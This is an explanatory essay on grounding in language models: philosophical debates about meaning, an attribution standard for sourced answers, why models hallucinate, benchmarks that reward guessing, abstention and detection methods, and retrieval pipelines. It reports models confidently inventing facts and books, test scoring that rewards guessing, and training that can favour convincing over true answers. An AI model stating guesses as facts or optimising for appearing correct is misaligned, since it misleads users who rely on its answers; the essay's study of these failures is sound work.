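Developers could answer many of these questions without publishing their training data. Liu and colleagues point out that their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Their own setup runs on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage. A developer could let authors submit a passage and tell them how many training documents contain it. Returning only a count would avoid exposing other people's copyrighted or personal text, a risk Liu and colleagues see in showing the documents themselves. The developer could also limit queries so that competitors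 could not work out what its collection contains.

Requests about influence would cost more to answer. The TrackStar index for 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes, and at the same rate OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes. A large company could afford that, but the retraining tests give little reason to trust the scores for single documents. With exact search, an author who receives a count of zero has to take the developer's word that the index is complete. To verify that, someone with confidential access would have to compare the index with the files the developer used for training.

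## What it means for a model to be grounded

A complete index of the training data would show which documents contain the words of an answer, but not whether the answer is true or what its words refer to. People use "ungrounded" to describe both problems. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses of "grounding" in research on language and AI, and note that researchers often confuse them.

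Referential grounding is the connection between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world it is about, such as the connection between "Paris" and the city. Evidential grounding is the support that an identified source gives to a statement. Factual accuracy is a statement's agreement with the facts, whatever its source. These three properties do not always occur together.

### Hard cases

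Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a one-sentence article which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. The article would fully support a model's faithful summary of it, but the summary would still be false. Summarising more carefully would not correct the error, because the error is in the article.

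If the model instead writes that Gödel proved the theorem and cites the same article, the claim is true but its source contradicts it. A better citation would fix this, but without one, a reader who checks the source has a reason to reject a true claim.

A correct guess has no source. The model that correctly named Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died was probably guessing from his name. An accuracy test counts that answer as a success, but the model provided nothing anyone could use to check it, and the same kind of guess would be wrong about an Ethiopian who died in Boston.

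When a model relies on an instrument, whether its statement is true can depend on whether it reports the reading or the quantity being measured. Suppose a thermometer in a vaccine fridge shows 5 °C when the fridge is at 11 °C. If a model reports that the thermometer shows 5 °C, its statement is supported and true. If it reports that the fridge is at 5 °C, the statement has the same support but is false. The hospital needs to recalibrate the thermometer, because changing the model would not correct the reading.

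A model's words can refer to real people and things even when most of what it writes is wrong, so referential grounding does not separate true statements from false ones. The sentence about Peano is false because "Peano" refers to Peano, who did not prove the theorem. If the name referred to nobody, the sentence would not be a false claim about anyone.

### Harnad's dictionary

The dispute over whether a machine's words can refer to anything is older than foundation models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the output, just as they can interpret the words in a book. Harnad asked how the symbols could have a meaning that did not depend on people interpreting them.

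Harnad compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. An adult might conceivably manage it, since cryptologists decipher ancient languages using a language they already speak and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, so the size of today's training sets would not have answered his objection.

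Harnad proposed solving the problem by connecting a basic vocabulary to the senses. A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then identify the first zebra it sees. He suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise the basic categories.

Language models are neural networks, which Harnad did not count as symbol systems. But a model that learns only from text still has no sensory input. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word alongside other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such numbers could be about anything, and they call this the vector grounding problem.

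### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict one castaway's replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that castaway's place.

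The octopus can manage small talk. When the remaining castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it replies with praise it has seen in similar exchanges. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give a useful answer, because it cannot connect the word "stick" with any object.

The argument behind the story has two premises and a conclusion:

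1. A language model's training signal consists of form alone, meaning observable language such as marks, sounds or bytes.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. A system that learns from form alone therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding e means working out i. Plain text contains expressions but not the intentions behind them, so a learner gets only the expression from each pair, however much text it is given.

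Bender and Koller offer a second example. Suppose someone trains a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Nobody would expect a correct answer, and Bender and Koller think this is because the training material doesn't connect the text to the photographs.

The story also contains a prediction that a system trained on text must soon be found out, which has held up less well than the argument. Bender and Koller typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because the web is full of instructions for building things,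 while the octopus had heard mostly small talk. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore discuss a version in which nobody ever notices the octopus, so the only remaining question is whether its messages mean anything.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the second premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They point out that "justice" has no object to point at and that a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms are meaningful. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or sell them only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is something you pay for so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its role, which consists of its relations to other concepts such as payment and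 delivery.

People's concepts shape what they write, so a model could recover many of the relations between those concepts from text, much as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment that gives some evidence that models do this. Researchers showed GPT-3 how a few colour words correspond to the numerical codes computers use for colours, and it then produced good codes for colour words it had not been shown. The model had apparently learned from text how the colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the codes.

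Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations alone can fit more than one world. If a model knew only that east is opposite west and that the sun rises in the east, its knowledge would fit our world and a mirror image of it equally well, so something else has to determine which world the words are about.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of meaning, relevant to some words and not to others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, so their objection limits the second premise without refuting it. The octopus could know nearly as much about "contract" as the castaways do, but it would still lack some of their knowledge of coconuts and bears.

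### Reference without knowledge

Mandelkern and Linzen object to how the skeptic treats form. In their example, Luke, a student who has never heard of Peano, reads a false article about him and texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The message is false, but it is about Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand by chance, it would not be about anyone.

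Luke has no knowledge of Peano that the ants lack, except for one false belief. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he differs from them because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They take this idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to those who can. A language model's training text consists of words with this kind of history. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words could inherit their reference from that text, even though the model has never encountered the things themselves.

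Bender and Koller and Mandelkern and Linzen could both be right, because they ask different questions. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words have that relation to things. The octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not pick one out of a pile.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the way chatbots converse is some evidence for counting them as members of the speech community, but they leave open whether models' words refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against their view by appealing to intentions. In one example, Luke knows almost nothing about Peano but can still intend to refer to him. This shows that such an intention requires very little knowledge, but not that a word can refer when nobody has the intention.

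Piantadosi and Hill would reply that a model's sentences come from internal states with a conceptual role, which gives them a kind of intention. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as an intention, and philosophers have no agreed test for that.

### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and accepted that a system trained on other kinds of data might learn some meaning. The first premise describes fewer and fewer models, because developers now post-train their models with feedback and many models also learn from images.

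Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human feedback can give a language model's internal states the function of tracking facts. In the theories they draw on, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Some neurons in the visual cortex, for example, detect edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. When one fires without an edge present, it misrepresents the scene. Pretraining gives a language model only the function of predicting the next token, and text alone determines whether it has succeeded. But when human raters reward truthful answers, success depends partly on facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model trained this way understands anything, or that its answers are usually correct.

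The weakness of training on human ratings is that raters can reward only what seems true to them. If a rater cannot check whether a book exists and prefers the answer with the fuller citation, training will favour convincing citations. It is then unclear whether the model has acquired the function of stating facts or of satisfying raters. Automatic checks are better in this respect, because whether a program returns the right number doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Bender and Koller themselves accepted that tests pairing a program's inputs with its outputs would provide partial grounding for a programming language.

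Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, wrote a commentary on Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models. In the passage quoted in Stanford HAI's reply, he named perception, interaction, action in a physical world, and language grounded in that world as important components of AI. Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding was important and answered that foundation models need not be language models. They cited CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and MERLOT, which learns from YouTube videos and their transcribed speech. They also mentioned PIGLeT, which combines a language model with a neural model of physical dynamics.

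These examples answer the part of Malik's criticism that concerns perception. They answer the part about action less well, because CLIP and MERLOT learn from photographs and videos that people took and cannot, for example, move a cup to find out what happens.

Images help with the tasks that Bender and Koller described, since a model that has seen captioned photographs can pick out a coconut. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's data would be far richer than text, but it would still be learning from records that other beings had produced, with no account of how its states come to be about the world.

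A tool can connect a model to the world while it is answering. If the model reads a thermometer before it reports a fridge's temperature, its answer changes when the reading does. The octopus could not help with the bear because it had no access to the island. Access to a thermometer doesn't settle whether the model means anything by its answer, since a thermostat also responds to temperature and few people would say that it means anything. For the hospital, though, a current reading is much more useful than a guess based on typical fridge temperatures.

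### A test for evidential grounding

Evidential grounding is easier to test than reference because people can inspect both the statement and its source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A system meets the standard if it provides a source P with a statement s, and an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

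The statement must also make sense without the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." The person checking the answer first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out, so the statement passes. The date of the statement also matters, because "He died over 15 years ago" can be true in one year and false in another.

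In their trials, Rashkin and colleagues first showed annotators each output without its source and asked whether they could understand it. Annotators who saw the source at this stage might have used it to fill gaps in the output. Those who understood the output then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the output. An output failed if it contained even one unsupported detail or a misleading omission.

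Pairs of annotators agreed about nine times in ten on whether an answer was supported. Their verdicts also varied with the information the models received. Models trained to answer from a document met the standard in about 87% of their intelligible answers when they were given the document, and in about 22–25% when they were not.

Two of the researchers also judged a small sample and were stricter than the annotators. The researchers rejected an answer about a charity fund that John Mayer created, for instance, apparently because the source's sentence about the fund gives its founder's name only as "mayer". The annotators probably relied on what they already knew. The standard leaves some room for such disagreement because it depends on an ordinary reader, and readers differ in what they take for granted.

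To see how the test works on a longer answer, suppose a job seeker missed appointments on 3 August and 7 September 2026 and asks an assistant what will happen. The assistant's source is this invented notice from the welfare office:

> The office suspends the payment of anyone who misses two appointments within six months. It restores the payment if the person gives a good reason within five days of the suspension. A medical certificate counts as a good reason.

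The assistant answers: "The office will suspend your payment. It will restore the payment if you give a good reason within five working days. A medical certificate counts as a good reason. Most people get their payment back."

| Claim, written out in full | What the notice says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The office will suspend the payment of a job seeker who missed appointments on 3 August and 7 September 2026 | Two missed appointments within six months lead to suspension | Supported |
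| The office will restore the payment if the job seeker gives a good reason within five working days of the suspension | The limit is five days | Not supported |
| A medical certificate counts as a good reason | The same | Supported |
| Most people whose payments the office suspends get them back | Nothing | Not supported |

The first claim requires a little reasoning about dates, as Harrison's age did. The second contains a one-word error that could cost the job seeker money. If the office suspends the payment on a Thursday, she has until Tuesday, but the answer suggests she has until the following Thursday. The last claim may well be true, but it fails because nothing in the notice supports it.

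Under the rule used in the trials, the whole answer fails. This is sensible for comparing systems, but a user learns more from a separate verdict on each claim, because she would know that she needs to check the deadline but not the sentence about the certificate.

A claim can pass the test and still be false, since the notice itself may be out of date. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. True claims can also fail. In their trial on news articles, summaries made of sentences copied from the article met the standard 99.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% for highlights that journalists had written for the same kind of article. A system can score well by only copying, so the standard is a poor measure of how useful a summary is.

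### Which disputes affect reliability

Researchers disagree about whether models' words have meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Some recent work combines the rival positions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), for example, argues that when people use words to refer to things, they leave patterns in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

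People who need reliable answers can leave this question open. Harnad noted that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that a program that does its job well, such as an automated dictionary, needs no meaning of its own. Luke's case shows that reference doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since his words refer to Peano but his message is still wrong. Similarly, the books that Deloitte's chatbot attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford do not exist, whether or not the chatbot referred to her.

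Two questions in this dispute have practical consequences. The first is how much a model can learn from text about physical situations that nobody has described. Bender and Koller predicted that text would not be enough, and researchers can test this by giving models measurements and problems that are absent from the training data. The second is whether feedback rewards true answers or convincing ones, which affects how often a model confidently states something false.

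The attribution standard addresses neither question, and it applies only when a system cites a source. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone usually cites none, so the only way to measure its accuracy is to check its answers against the facts.

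## False answers from memory

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

Researchers call a confident false statement like this a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to two stages of development. Pretraining produces some even if every training text is true, and developers then compare models on tests that reward guessing.

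### Recognising a true statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task than writing, which is to sort given statements into valid ones and errors. In their set-up, half the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting. The researchers look up the probability it gives to a statement and count the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

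err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, δ is the gap between the total probability the language model gives to the statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of real text.

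Suppose a model's training data mentions 1,000 people equally often but gives the birthdays of only 800. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. For the other 200 people, the model spreads its probability evenly over the year. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the model classifies all 200 true birthdays as errors. These are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. With δ at zero, at least 0.20 − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%, of the birthdays the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a random date is right one time in 365.

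The proof deals separately with false statements that the model rates too high and true statements that it rates too low. If a false statement gets a probability above the cut-off, the model will write it at least that often. If true statements fall below the cut-off, a calibrated model still assigns about the right total probability to the statements below it. The few true statements there can account for only a little of that total, so most of the rest goes to false ones.

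Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little weight overall, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss, and training usually makes such easy improvements. So the training that makes a model good at predicting text also makes it produce plausible dates for people whose birthdays were not in its training data.

### Facts that appear once

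Nobody can count the facts missing from a training set, but the facts that appear in it only once can be used to estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing worked out the method, which applies to samples of any kind. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a collection are about people whose birthdays appear only once in it, about a fifth of further birthday statements would be about birthdays not yet seen.

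Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For birthdays, their bound is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term matters when N is small. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The researchers also describe a learning method whose error rate is barely higher than the bound, so the bound is close to the best possible for facts that follow no pattern.

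They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many other facts the model never saw. The model may have memorised some of the facts it saw once, so those aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The bound fits birthdays, and it fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times. It explains invented books, such as those in the Deloitte report, less well. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. Yet publications usually appear in several places, such as library catalogues, CVs and other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low.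 In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are simply worse than databases at storing titles. That is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

Some errors come from a poor model, not from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found one. Training text also contains mistakes that a model can learn, so a theory that assumes error-free text may underestimate error rates.

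### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it leaves those 40 blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 68 and gives 32 false answers. A developer who wants the higher score will choose the model that guesses.

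*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank ahead by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

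p − (1 − p)L

points for answering. That is more than the 0 points for a blank only if p > L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points for answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering makes no difference to the expected score. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and 90% requires 9. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.

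Penalties alone don't tell a model how cautious to be, so the researchers would also state the scoring rule in every question. A model could then guess freely in a quiz but be more careful when asked for the load limit of a lift. They would add the rule to popular benchmarks rather than rely on special hallucination tests, because few developers advertise their scores on those tests. The proposal's weakness, they acknowledge, is that ordinary users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be.

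### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define an artificial world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and some computer program could produce all of those answers. A model hallucinates in that world if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

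Their proof uses an argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. It lists all the models, at every stage of training, against all possible questions, and then constructs a set of "correct" answers that contradicts each model somewhere. With three models and three questions that have numerical answers, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
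|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 7 | 3 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Each correct answer is one more than the bold number above it, so Model 1 fails on Question 1, Model 2 fails on Question 2, and so on for every model in the infinite list. A small change to the construction makes every model fail on infinitely many questions.

The proof assumes that the truth could be any computable function, including one built to contradict the models. It therefore shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but not how often a model is wrong in ours. Even infinitely many failures may be harmless if they all concern questions too long for anyone to type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this general point in its title. Xu and colleagues' list of problems that take too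 long to compute is more relevant in practice. For instance, a model cannot list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet when n is large, because there are 2ⁿ of them.

Formally, "I don't know" counts as a mismatch like any other wrong output. But Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict the claim to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. They also say their general theorem does not cover models that can consult a database or search engine.

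Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could name the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and never hallucinate, because it would respond to everything else with "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, said in a talk published by FAR.AI, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

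Their own lower bound depends on different assumptions from Xu's. It requires a calibrated model, true training text, and facts that the model cannot work out from a pattern, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid output. A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration, and training it to decline does this. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier proof, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), counts as a fact anything the source of the training text could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later theorem lets the researcher choose what counts as an error, including actual falsehoods.

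The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A model that has to answer every question will get some wrong, but it can avoid those errors if it is allowed to decline. But the program with the calculator is safe and nearly useless, so the practical problem is how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid the false ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has the relevant information. Lindsey and colleagues found one when they used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but replied that it could not tell when they asked about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name. In the graphs, features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress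 them. "Michael Batkin" does not activate the familiar-name features, so the model refuses. When the researchers activated those features artificially for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall a correct title, so it produced one that was plausible for someone in his field.

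*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar signals in Google's open Gemma models for athletes, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the signal for unknown names made a chat model refuse questions about names it normally recognized. When the signal for known names was strengthened instead, the model invented details about unfamiliar ones. Both signals were already present in the base model, before it was trained to refuse, so later training seems to connect these existing signals to whether the model answers.

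A model can give a false answer about a person when it is familiar with the name but does not know the fact in question. This may be how the invented books in the Deloitte report came about, though nobody outside OpenAI can check. Lisa Burton Crawford's name could easily have appeared in the training data without the model retaining the titles of her works.

### How AA-Omniscience scores models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that penalises false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to programming. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed easy or ambiguous ones. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place; "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong.

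Unlike Google's FACTS tests, some of which supply documents or a search tool, AA-Omniscience makes models answer from memory. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and another model grades the replies. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

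The net score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so it rewards answering when the model's confidence is above 50%. The name "hallucination rate" is misleading, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not the share of its answers that are false.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

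In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for current models from *AA-Omniscience* and released the rest as version 1.1. Most scores fell for that reason alone, so they are not comparable with scores on the old version. If anything, the revision makes the progress since 2025 look smaller. On 1 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High) ranked first on version 1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Part of the question set is public, so developers could train on it, but 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, which is good evidence that widespread cheating had not inflated the results.

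Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. The other 10% were partly correct or declined. Wrong answers therefore made up about 69% (22/32) of the questions it did not get right. Because the figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the company gives a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is now the percentage correct, the percentage wrong is 0.11 × (100 − c), so:

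c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

c = 65/1.11 ≈ 59

Carbon therefore answered only about 59% of the questions correctly, again judging from rounded figures, but it got under 5% wrong. The other 37% or so were partly correct or unanswered. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable but scored higher because it declined to answer far more often.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable scores nine points higher than Carbon. Their scores are equal at a penalty of roughly half a point, and with a penalty of 3 points Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Both models might answer differently if told about the penalty. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since its net score was not among the top three, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

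The company selected questions that current models get wrong, so Fable's 22% is not a measure of its error rate in ordinary use. The test also doesn't measure how well a model would do with a search engine.

### What the remedies cost

Training a model to decline questions can prevent many wrong answers with little loss of correct ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's rate of correct answers was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its rate of wrong answers was 49 points lower. The two models differ in other ways too, so abstention training cannot account for the whole difference. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

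Other models lose more correct answers by declining questions. In the *Nature* experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 37% right. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, so it might as well guess, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed the same, this would mean it correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it had previously declined. Declining them was still sensible under any rule that requires more than 50% confidence to answer.

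Confidence targets help less than they should in theory, because models overestimate their chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. Stating a 1-point penalty for wrong answers in the question raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, the models declined to answer more often than before, but not nearly often enough. All four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

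A check from outside can catch some of that overconfidence. The same researchers had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they disagreed, the system declined. The percentages below, before and after this check, follow from the rounded scores in the *Nature* paper and may be off by a point or two:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
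| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

GPT-5 lost 7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half. However, GPT-5's users would get no answer to 44% of these questions, and the system has to run the model three times.

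Semantic entropy refines the same idea. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer a question about ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. If P(C) is the share of probability in group C, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

"Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one group, so a model that gives only these answers has an entropy of zero. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai form three groups of one third each, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1. High entropy suggests that the model is making up its answer.

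Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping and 50% for chance. A detector this accurate might flag 72% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, withholding the flagged answers would remove about 22 wrong answers and 20 right ones, leaving about 8 wrong ones. The method also misses errors the model repeats consistently, such as a popular misconception it learned in training.

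Internal probes avoid repeated sampling because they read the model's activations while it writes a single answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes ranked invented and real items correctly 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. At the same kind of setting as before, a detector this good would still flag about 18% of correct items. A department that rents a closed model also cannot build such probes.

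All of these methods require someone to decide how many refusals are as bad as one wrong answer, and a model working from memory has no way to look up the answer when it declines. A search engine could find some of the missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search fails, a test that gives no credit for a blank still rewards a guess.

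## Answers drawn from documents and search

Many assistants now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the web or a collection of documents, adds what it finds to the model's input, and has the model answer from that text. The model can then use facts it never learned in training, and the user gets a source to check. But the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong text or the model misreads what it is given.

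### One question, step by step

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. At the end of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a journalist an answer naming Francis as the current pope. The journalists were collecting answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

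A typical RAG system answers "Who is the Pope?" in six steps:

1. Query: the software turns the question into search terms.
2. Search: it looks for matching pages in an index.
3. Ranking: it sorts the matches by a relevance score.
4. Selection: it picks a few passages that fit into the model's input.
5. Generation: the model writes an answer from the question and the passages.
6. Citation: the system attaches sources to the answer or to single claims in it.

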